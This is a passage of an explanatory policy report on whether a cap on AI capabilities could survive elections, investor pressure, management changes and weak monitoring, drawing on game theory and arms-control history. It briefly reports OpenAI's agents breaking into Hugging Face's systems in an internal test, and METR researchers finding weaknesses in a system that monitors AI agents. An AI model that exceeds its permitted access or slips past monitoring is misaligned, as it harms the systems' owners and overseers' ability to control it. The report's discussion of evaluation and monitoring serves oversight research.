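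An American president who favoured a cap and expected to lose the next election could think the same way about AI. But the model relies on a treaty's power to bind later governments, and a self-enforcing cap binds a successor government only if it would be worse off if it left. The effect is also strongest when a country's conduct matters little to others, whereas one country's recklessness with AI could harm the whole world.

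### Plan A and the elections it would have to survive

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" shows how much an AI restraint agreement depends on changes of leader. The scenario, published as *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 presidential election, and the two governments reach an agreement in 2029. They hold AI at about the level of top human experts from 2030 and then pause until 2040. A reader's guide, *A short summary of AI 2040*, calls the plan "basically just an arms control deal". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers argue superintelligence can't be avoided forever but can be slowed until the world is ready.

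The plan therefore needs the United States to elect a president willing to join the agreement and then not elect one who would leave it. Presidential elections take place during the agreement in 2032 and 2036, and at its end in 2040. If each of the inaugurations in 2033 and 2037 had a 30 percent chance of bringing in a president who would leave, the agreement would have a 49 percent chance of surviving both. For an 80 percent chance, the risk at each would have to be below about 11 percent. The real risk would differ between the two, since a president who signed the agreement and won a second term would be unlikely to abandon it in 2033.

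The end of the pause could also coincide with a president's final term. Someone who became president in 2033 and won again in 2036 would serve that term from 2037 to 2041. Both governments would already have less reason to hold back in that period because they would know the restart was coming. By then, voters might be thinking mostly about other effects of AI. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with one of the scenario's creators. A candidate in 2036 could blame the agreement for that or promise to protect people by keeping it.

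Longer agreements would face more elections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes delaying superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can develop it safely. An agreement that started in mid-2029 and lasted 20 years would have to survive five inaugurations. If each carried a 30 percent risk of ending the agreement, its chance of surviving all five would be 17 percent.

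Changes of leader also create opportunities to reach an agreement. Suppose China is always willing to accept a cap, and each US president who takes office from 2029 has an even chance of favouring one. The chance that at least one of the first two presidents signs is then 75 percent. Once one has signed, the chance that the next two both keep the agreement is only 25 percent if each decides afresh, because either of them could end it. The cap is more likely to last if leaving it would be worse than never having joined. A president who would never have signed might still keep an existing cap if withdrawal meant an immediate race with China.

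## How do investors and changes of management affect a company's restraint?

Investors can weaken a company's restraint by demanding high returns, by refusing to finance a company that slows down, or by rewarding its managers for quick results. They can also strengthen it, because a manager who owns shares loses money as soon as investors expect a costly race. Their effect depends largely on whether they think a capability cap would protect AI companies' profits or end their growth. In November 2026 they sold AI shares heavily when they feared limits on data centres, but a six-week training delay at Anthropic did not deter them. Neither event shows how they would respond to a cap that lasted for years.

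### Returns, funding and tenure

The return investors demand sets the rate at which a company discounts its future profits. If they want 10 percent a year, a profit of 1.10 next year is worth 1 today, so the discount factor is 1/1.10, or 0.91. At 30 percent, the factor is 0.77. If the cap has an 80 percent chance of still being useful next year, as in the running example, the effective discount factors are 0.73 and 0.62. Both are above the critical value of 0.5. The cap would hold until investors demanded more than 60 percent a year.

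If rivals needed two years to discover a breach, however, the cap would fail once investors demanded annual returns of more than about 13 percent. Real companies demand nearly that much. In a survey published in 1995, the economists James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found that chief executives of large American companies wanted new projects to return about 12 percent a year after inflation.

A company that spends more than it earns also has to keep raising money. If it fails, it leaves the game, much as a leader does after losing an election. If its investors want a 10 percent return and it has an 80 percent chance of raising the next round, its effective discount factor is 0.91 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.58. A manager's risk of losing the job has a similar effect if their pay depends on each year's profit.

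| Company's situation | Return demanded | Chance of raising money | Chance that the manager stays | Effective discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0.73 |
| Demanding investors | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0.62 |
| Needs new money | 10% | 80% | 100% | 0.58 |
| Manager may leave | 10% | 100% | 85% | 0.62 |
| All three problems | 30% | 80% | 85% | 0.42 |

*All chances are per year, and the cap has an 80 percent chance of staying useful each year.*

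The last row probably counts the risk of running out of money twice. Investors demand high returns from young companies partly because many of them fail. An investor who wants 10 percent on average, and expects a 15 percent chance each year of losing everything, needs about 29 percent from the companies that survive. If the 30 percent in the table already covers the risk of running out of money, the result is 0.52 and the cap just holds.

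The funding calculation also assumes that investors treat the company the same way whether it keeps the cap or breaches it. On that assumption, and at a required return of 10 percent, the company would keep the cap if its yearly chance of raising money were at least 69 percent. If investors would always finance a company that breached the cap but might abandon one that kept it, the yearly chance of raising money under the cap would have to be at least 84 percent. The risk of being abandoned is greatest for a company that slows down alone. If every leading company kept the cap, investors would have no faster competitor to finance instead.

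Cartels seem to depend more on their members' own discount rates than on market interest rates, so each company's finances matter. Anthropic could easily pay for a short pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion on hand in October, before it sold shares to the public. A long cap would be harder to afford. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and owes the money whatever happens to its business. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so if it stopped releasing better models, its sales could fall long before its bills did.

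### How short-sighted are companies?

The best-known evidence of corporate short-termism is a survey of 401 financial executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, published as *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80 percent said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. About 55 percent would delay a new project to meet one, even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value, and 78 percent would give up some value to make earnings smoother.

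Economists disagree about how widespread short-termism is. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found in 2015 that listed American companies invested substantially less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices reacted most to earnings news. Steven Kaplan objected in 2018 that critics had been warning about short-termism for decades, yet profits had not fallen, as they should have if companies had neglected their future for that long.

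Pressure for quick profits could even help a company keep to a cap. The executives in the survey would cut research to meet their targets, and an AI company might likewise postpone an expensive training run. But the pressure makes a cap harder to keep when a new model earns back its cost quickly, as Anthropic's recent models seem to.

Investors in AI don't look especially impatient. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investment page, puts Anthropic's market value on November 30 at nearly $1.42 trillion, about 40 times its revenue in the year to September. Investors would pay that only if they expected much larger profits years from now. They already give those later profits a lot of weight, so their view of a cap probably depends on how they think it would affect them.

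### How shares can make a manager keep a cap

The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo argued in *Stock-Related Compensation and Product-Market Competition* (2000) that paying managers in shares can make price-fixing easier to sustain. A manager who undercuts the other members of a cartel raises this year's profit. But investors expect a price war to follow, so the share price falls immediately and the manager's own shares lose value before the war begins.

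The payoff table shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose investors have a discount factor of 0.9, and a manager who will leave at the end of the year receives the same small percentage of the year's profit and of the company's value when she leaves. If the company keeps the cap, the year's profit is 3 and investors value its future profits at 27, which makes 30 in total. If it breaches, the year's profit is 5, but investors expect a race and value future profits at only 9, which makes 14. The manager therefore earns more by keeping the cap, even though she is leaving. A manager paid only on the year's profit would breach, because that profit would be 5 instead of 3.

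Spagnolo's result holds only if investors foresee the punishment. If the breach were secret and investors assumed that a profit of 5 would continue for ever, they would value the future at 45 and the manager's total would rise to 50. Paying managers in shares would then reward secret breaches, which are the most damaging kind. Companies can prevent this by making managers hold their shares until rivals have had time to find out and respond. Spagnolo showed that deferring the reward can remove the whole short-run gain from cheating, so that even a very impatient manager has no reason to cheat.

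*Managerial Incentives and Collusive Behavior* (2005) extended the argument to other kinds of pay. A capped bonus makes a sudden jump in profit less attractive to the manager. If the bonus stopped rising once profit reached 4, the critical discount factor would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, and if the bonus stopped rising at 3, the manager would gain nothing from a breach. A manager with a secure, well-paid job also has more to lose from a price war that could end it.

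Antitrust law usually forbids what Spagnolo describes, and it also restricts agreements between AI companies. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company over an alleged deal to slow AI development, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

### Would a cap protect profits or end growth?

Spagnolo's argument works for a cap only if investors expect a breach to lower the company's value. In the example above, suppose they thought a breach would either win lasting dominance worth 6 a year or leave the company with nothing. If they put the chance of winning above 46 percent, the company's value would rise when it breached, and a manager with shares would gain from the breach.

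Some smaller AI developers think a cap would benefit the leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told WKAR that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind. But his argument assumes that the followers would also have to stop. Under a fixed ceiling they could catch up, as China could with the United States, and customers would then have less reason to pay extra for the best model. Models that developers release for free trail the leaders by only about four months, according to research cited by Yeni Şafak, and the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97 percent since the end of 2024. Investors in a leading company would therefore probably prefer a speed limit for everyone over a fixed ceiling.

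A limit on self-improvement looks especially harmful to Anthropic because of the company's plans. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The danger of losing to rivals would shrink if they faced the same limit.

An investor who owns shares in several AI companies should be more favourable to a cap. Someone with equal stakes in both parties in the payoff table receives 6 in total if both keep the cap, 5 if one breaches and 2 if both race, so even a single breach leaves them worse off. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. But both companies sell Anthropic computing power, so a cap that reduced training would reduce those sales.

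### Two days on the stock market

On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributes the fall to fears that the Democrats' victory would stall data centre construction. UBS analysts estimated that about 30 percent of the American capacity expected in 2028 could be at risk.

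Shares in the suppliers of this expansion fell much further than shares in the large companies that build and use AI. During the day Nvidia lost 9 percent and the chipmaker AMD 15 percent, while Amazon lost 2.5 percent and Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2 percent. This fits the idea that a limit on growth does less harm to companies that already have strong models and customers. But Amazon and Alphabet also have large businesses outside AI, which would have limited their losses anyway.

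The fall is weak evidence of how investors would react to a cap on capability that both countries kept. Investors were worried about American restrictions that China would not share, and higher interest rates were already making it hard for smaller firms to borrow. A shared cap could leave existing data centres busy serving customers. Still, chipmakers and data-centre companies would have good reason to lobby against any agreement that reduced future construction, even if AI developers could accept it.

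On November 30, when Amodei announced the six-week training delay, Anthropic's shares instead rose 15.9 percent to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news could explain the rise, so it is not clear evidence that investors reward caution. The shares joined the MSCI global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy them, and there was speculation that November sales had beaten expectations.

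EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus that it was postponing the training of a new model for more than a month. The share price on November 30 is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. They knew about it when they bought the shares at $83 eleven days earlier, which is better evidence that they could tolerate a short delay.

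### Going public, and waiting

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on November 19, the largest initial public offering on record. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic had warned buyers in its prospectus that its precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster. That warning would strengthen its position if shareholders later complained about a pause. But the prospectus contains no promise to slow down alone. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic commits to admitting outside evaluators and leaves other measures to pace AI development to the industry as a whole.

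OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering in June, then decided to wait until 2027. Altman said that, with everything happening in AI safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public. He added that the company felt no pressure to do so, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026). OpenAI also had enough money to wait. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told employees in August that the $122 billion it raised in March "gives us flexibility", Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reported. A company with less money might have gone public even if it shared Altman's view about safety.

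It is hard to tell whether preparing for its IPO made Anthropic less cautious. In early September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned that safeguards on its new model might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic had announced that its own safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often. Anthropic's reduction could reflect commercial pressure, or safeguards that had become better at recognising harmless questions.

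### A pledge dropped and a pause taken

Anthropic had already weakened its main promise of restraint while it was still private. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. In February 2026 it removed that requirement and promised to publish safety plans and risk reports instead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as saying it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who was against "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

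Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* suggests that the real reason Anthropic dropped its pledge was money. Anthropic made the pledge when investors valued the company at $4 billion, still had the pledge at a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, and dropped it at $380 billion, in the same month that it closed a large funding round. The timing fits this explanation, since a pause costs more when there is more revenue to lose, but it fits Kaplan's equally well. A company that holds back alone gets the worst payoff in the table, which would be reason enough to drop the pledge even without investors.

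Nine months later, Anthropic paused anyway. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

Outsiders can only guess what the delay will cost Anthropic. Its revenue grew by 47 percent from the second quarter to the third. If a six-week delay in training pushed back all future growth at that rate by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16 percent lower than without the delay. The true loss should be much smaller, because existing models keep selling and Anthropic released new ones on November 9.

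A company may give up more by holding back a finished model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding its Mythos model from February to June. This is better evidence of restraint than the six-week delay because customers could have bought Mythos at once, though the estimate is Anthropic's own. Tech Trenches points out that, for the later delay, nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check when the work begins. A rival therefore could not have relied on either decision as proof that Anthropic would keep a cap.

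### Can a board hold out against investors?

OpenAI's founders tried to keep investors from overriding the company's restraint by giving a nonprofit board control. On November 17, 2023, the board used that power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote, but Microsoft, the largest of them, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

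A later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the dismissal had not been about safety or the pace of development, so the crisis isn't evidence of what would happen to a board that tried to enforce a cap. But it shows that legal control gives a board little power if the staff can take their knowledge to a company that will pay them to continue the work. The threat to leave would be weaker if every possible employer kept the same cap.

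OpenAI's former limit on investors' profits could also have helped. From 2019 it capped them, at first at 100 times the amount invested, with anything more going to the nonprofit. Such a limit hardly affects ordinary profits, but it reduces what investors would gain from lasting dominance. In the earlier lottery example, no amount of patience could sustain the agreed cap when a breach had a 50 percent chance of winning 6 a round. If the owners could keep only 4 of the 6, a discount factor of 0.67 would be enough to sustain it. OpenAI gave up the profit limit when it restructured in October 2025.

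Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI to keep investors from taking control. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Public shareholders who disliked a pause could sell their shares but not replace the managers who ordered it.

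This also protects a cap against changes of management. Suppose five companies agree on a cap, each has a 10 percent chance of new management every year, and half of all new managers would leave the agreement. The chance that all five are still in it after five years is 28 percent. Founders who can't be dismissed would improve those odds if they supported the cap. But if they changed their minds, outside shareholders couldn't stop them. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and most of them would presumably get richer if the company grew faster.

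## What terms help a cap hold among parties with short horizons?

Impatient parties are more likely to keep a capability cap if they discover each other's breaches quickly, receive something every year for complying, and must give long notice before leaving. Faster detection probably helps most, unless even a short lead would be decisive. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed since October to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but neither did so to check compliance with a cap. Deposits would work in theory, but the United States and China have nobody they both trust to hold them. Frequent renewal tends to weaken a cap, because the cap could end at any renewal date.

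### Finding a breach within months

The leader in the running example values next year's payoff at 0.54 of this year's. If the other side discovers and answers a breach within three months instead of a year, the relevant period becomes a quarter. The discount factor per period then rises to the fourth root of 0.54, or 0.86, even though the leader is no more patient than before.

The breach also has less time to produce gains. The payoffs in the table are per year, so a breach that lasts a quarter gains 0.5 instead of 2. The race that follows lowers the leader's payoff by about 3.0 in present value, six times the gain. If the breach is discovered after a year, the loss from the race is only about 1.2 times the gain.

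This assumes that a shorter breach brings a smaller gain. If three months of secret training were worth as much as a full year, the gain would be 2 and the loss from the race would be only 1.5 times as large. If three months were enough to win for good, no race would follow and discovery would come too late to deter anyone. Inspectors would then have to catch the preparations, such as chip purchases or a new data centre.

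The version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with a detection lag shows how much the lag matters at different levels of danger. In this version, new models earn profits, add to the danger and become visible to the rival only when a firm deploys them. The rival can never close a lead the firm built in secret before deployment.

Fudenberg and Koh find that joint pacing fails at every lag if the risk is low, because racing is worth more to both firms. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. If the risk is high enough, pacing survives at any lag, because a firm would lose from racing even if its rival never found out. The table applies their formula to the earlier example, with a constant hazard rate above the safety threshold.

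| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which joint pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

*Lags are in the model's units of time, which need not be years.*

Raising the hazard rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long. Firms that see little danger therefore need far better monitoring than firms that see a lot. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so monitoring makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

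The model treats internal systems as harmless until a firm deploys them, which is too optimistic. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. A firm that secretly broke the cap could therefore endanger everyone before it earned anything from doing so.

### Proof that a rival has stopped

A party also needs to know that the others are complying. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently. The danger lasts as long as either firm continues. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival learns that it has stopped and stops too.

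If the news travels too slowly, neither firm wants to stop first, and an endless race that is certain to end in disaster becomes an equilibrium. In one of their examples, where the firms discount profits at 10 percent a year, this happens when news takes more than 15 years on average. The limit is that long because the technology is extremely dangerous, with a hazard rate of 1 a year. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the limit would be seven years. With faster news, the firms do eventually stop, but each would rather the other stop first, so both continue for a while after they should have stopped.

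When firms distrust each other, faster news of whether a rival has stopped can undermine an agreed stopping date, although it also makes stopping first less harmful to the firm that does so. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever it learned. The two could still agree to stop on the same day without waiting for proof. But if proof would come quickly, a firm loses little by continuing past that day until it sees that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

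In the same example, suppose each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that the other would be willing to stop. If news takes more than about 28 months on average, the firms can still stop together at the start. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, the firms race for ever in every equilibrium. Below seven months, stopping first is worth the risk, and stopping together becomes possible again. Even with instant news, the chance that two willing firms race for ever can be as high as 30 percent in the model.

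With these numbers, this reversal happens only under deep distrust, when each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop between about 7 and 12 percent. Unlike the firms in the model, a party to a cap could also restart development. Still, the result suggests that inspectors should confirm everyone's compliance at the same time, so that nobody gains by waiting for the others to go first.

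### Have the companies let evaluators in?

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, the outside researchers in the first step of Amodei's plan, could shorten or eliminate the lag between internal progress and its discovery.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. On October 15 it said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The evaluators can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may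 also work for other companies.

A month later, OpenAI announced four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that they may examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and speak only to employees OpenAI selects. METR will study one large training run, Transluce will review OpenAI's safety tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models.

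Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these pilots fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. He points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A training run that breached a cap could fall outside the agreed scope. He was more impressed that OpenAI later published data on its models' perplexity over time, which would be useful for the perplexity limit that Altman favours.

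METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work shows that outsiders can measure progress that rivals can't see. But a company that wanted to hide a breach would cooperate less. In October, METR reported that two outside researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Evaluators who relied on a company's internal monitoring could miss whatever it misses.

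Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Those examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds.

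The tests are also unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from them about how a model behaves in other settings. Their unreliability matters less for a cap on computing power or on the timing of training runs, which evaluators could check from company records.

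A cap between the United States and China would need similar access in both countries. Each would fear that inspectors could pass on its secrets, which is one reason monitoring has a cost in Gan's model. Neither METR's role at Anthropic nor the OpenAI pilots give the American government any information about Chinese developers.

### Deposits and instalments

Losing money this year deters an impatient party more than the prospect of a race that lasts for decades. Suppose a party with a discount factor of 0.4 gives a deposit to a third party and forfeits it if the others discover a breach a year later. The party gains 2 from the breach, while the harm from the race that follows is equivalent to losing only 1.33 today. A deposit of 1.67 would make up the difference of 0.67, because losing 1.67 a year from now is equivalent to losing 0.67 today.

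Businesses already use arrangements of this kind. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that companies can give each other "hostages", such as investments that lose their value if the relationship ends, to support agreements that courts enforce poorly. His examples come from trade between firms, where neither side was likely to gain permanent dominance by cheating.

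An AI company's deposit might have to be enormous. If a breach raised Anthropic's market value of $1.42 trillion by 10 percent, its owners would gain $142 billion. If the other parties had only an even chance of discovering the breach, offsetting that gain without any other deterrent would take a deposit of $284 billion, more than Anthropic's October cash and the money it raised by going public combined. The threat of a race would reduce the deposit needed, but only for a company that expected to lose from a race.

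Two great powers would also have to agree on who held the money. A bank in either country would answer to that country's government, and a bank in a third country would be open to pressure from both. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. Chinese officials could reasonably fear losing a deposit made under an AI agreement in a dispute over Taiwan. Someone would have to decide whether a breach had occurred. If each side stood to receive the other's forfeited money, it would have a reason to make false accusations.

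Data centres could serve as deposits that each country keeps but stands to lose if it breaks the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and by the AI Futures Project to support cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. However, an attack could start a war, and a government that doubted its rival would take that risk might break the agreement anyway.

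If each party puts down a deposit that it loses by breaking the cap, the timing of repayment matters. A leader who ignores everything after leaving office would hardly miss money due back in ten years, but returning it in yearly instalments would give that leader something to lose while still in power. The parties could also reward compliance with shared benefits, such as access to markets or technology.

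If each party receives an extra payment b every year until the others discover that it has breached the cap, the critical discount factor falls from 0.5 to 2/(4 + b). In the earlier case where faster progress outside the cap reduced the leader's effective discount factor to 0.47, a yearly payment of 0.26 would be enough to keep the cap in place. If the leader also lost the payment for the year of the breach, 0.12 would be enough.

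Under the interim nuclear deal of 2013, Iran gained access to $4.2 billion of its frozen money in eight instalments over about six months. Two of the instalments depended on its progress in diluting enriched uranium. International inspectors reported that Iran was carrying out the agreed steps, and the deal lasted until the full agreement of 2015 replaced it.

North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States shows the limits of paying for compliance. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for yearly fuel oil deliveries and a promise of two nuclear reactors. The freeze held for about eight years under inspection, though the reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret effort to enrich uranium, the oil deliveries stopped, and the agreement collapsed. The payments had helped to keep the inspected programme frozen but had not prevented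 work elsewhere.

Advanced chips are probably the most valuable instalments the United States could offer China. Each shipment would make compliance more attractive but also make a later breach easier. Medical advances or a share of AI revenue would be safer, though probably less tempting. A new president could also stop the instalments over an unrelated dispute, so China would have less reason to rely on them.

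### Rules that are slow to change

Punishing a cheating leader personally works only while that leader remains in power, so a cap also needs terms that successors can't easily drop. The simplest way to do this is to write the cap into law. Unlike the voluntary White House accord, an Illinois law signed in July will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 1, 2028, and to publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

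The Illinois law shows how a statute could support a capability limit, though it doesn't set one. Because the law requires an audit, a company's next chief executive couldn't simply abandon it, as they could a voluntary one. Ending the requirement would take a new state law, federal legislation that overrides it, or a successful court challenge.

Treaties approved by the US Senate also seem to last longer than less formal executive agreements, as Julian Nyarko found in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019). But presidents may send their most widely supported agreements to the Senate, so the legal form may not be what makes them last. A minority of senators can also block a treaty, and a cap that only an executive agreement could achieve might be better than none.

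Even a ratified treaty can fail if one person can end it. In 2023, Congress barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar rule could protect an AI cap, but no court has decided whether Congress can restrict a president in this way, and the rule would not prevent a secret breach.

A notice period makes an open exit less attractive. In the payoff table, a government that abandons the cap without notice gets 5 until its rival responds, while the rival gets 0. If it had to keep complying for a year after giving notice, the rival could prepare, both would start racing together, and each would get 1. Staying under the cap gives each government 3, so neither would have a reason to leave. The rule works only if inspectors can tell that the departing government is still complying, because it could otherwise use the year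 to prepare in secret.

Notice can also delay an exit until after an election. Under the rules of the Paris climate agreement, Trump's first withdrawal took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after the election he lost. Biden rejoined, and the United States was out of the agreement for only 107 days. In January 2025 Trump gave notice again, at the start of a term, so the delay no longer protected the agreement. A one-year notice period would help a cap most against a president about to leave office.

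A permanent commission can keep a suspected breach from ending the agreement. The 1972 treaty on missile defences created one for the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1983, American intelligence discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that appeared to violate the treaty, and the United States raised it with the commission. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, and the treaty survived. An AI commission would have to settle disputes within months rather than years, before a suspected breach could give either side a lasting lead.

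### How long should a cap last?

A fixed term makes a cap easier to agree on but harder to keep, because the cap could lapse when each term ends. How much harder depends on how likely the parties are to renew it.

In the running example, a government that gives full weight to the years after its leader's departure has an effective discount factor of 0.76. It would comfortably keep an open-ended cap. If the cap has a fixed term, the government keeps it in the last year only if renewal is likely enough.

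| Length of each term | Lowest chance of renewal at which the cap holds |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 66% |
| 2 years | 52% |
| 5 years | 38% |
| 10 years | 33% |

*The others respond to a breach after one year, and a cap that the parties don't renew gives way to a race.*

A cap with short terms needs a higher chance of renewal each time, and it has to be renewed more often. With one-year terms and a 66 percent chance of each renewal, a cap would have about a 2 percent chance of reaching its eleventh year. With ten-year terms, it would reach that year a third of the time, even at the lowest renewal chance in the table.

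The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no fixed end date. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the size and total tonnage of their battleships. The treaty would end two years after one of them gave notice, but no earlier than the end of 1936. Japan, which resented having a smaller allowance than Britain and the United States, gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on December 31, 1936.

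The limits did not collapse as soon as the parties knew when they would end. Britain waited until January 1, 1937, the day after the treaty ended, to start building two new battleships. Japan designed battleships of nearly twice the permitted size during the notice period, but began building the first only in November 1937. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so starting a few months early would have brought little advantage. An AI developer could train and use a new model within a two-year notice period, so a cap would be much harder to maintain during that time.

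New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The two governments agreed to the extension two days before the treaty would have expired, and only after a change of president in Washington. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe those limits for another year if the United States did too, but the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

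The treaty's history shows how much renewal can depend on an election, and why governments should not restrict the number of extensions. Once the two sides had used the only extension allowed, they needed a new agreement to keep the limits in force, at a time when they could barely negotiate. The treaty's approaching end is not a good explanation for Russia's suspension, which came a year after the invasion of Ukraine.

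An AI cap could instead have a rolling term. Each year the parties would extend a five-year cap by one more year, so if they failed to agree, they would still have four years to settle the dispute. If everyone reasoned backwards perfectly from the end date, a single missed extension could still start a race immediately. But the naval powers and the students in the laboratory experiments usually cooperated until much closer to the end, so the cap would probably hold for some of the remaining years. The parties would need their fastest monitoring in those years, when an impatient government would have the least to lose from a breach.
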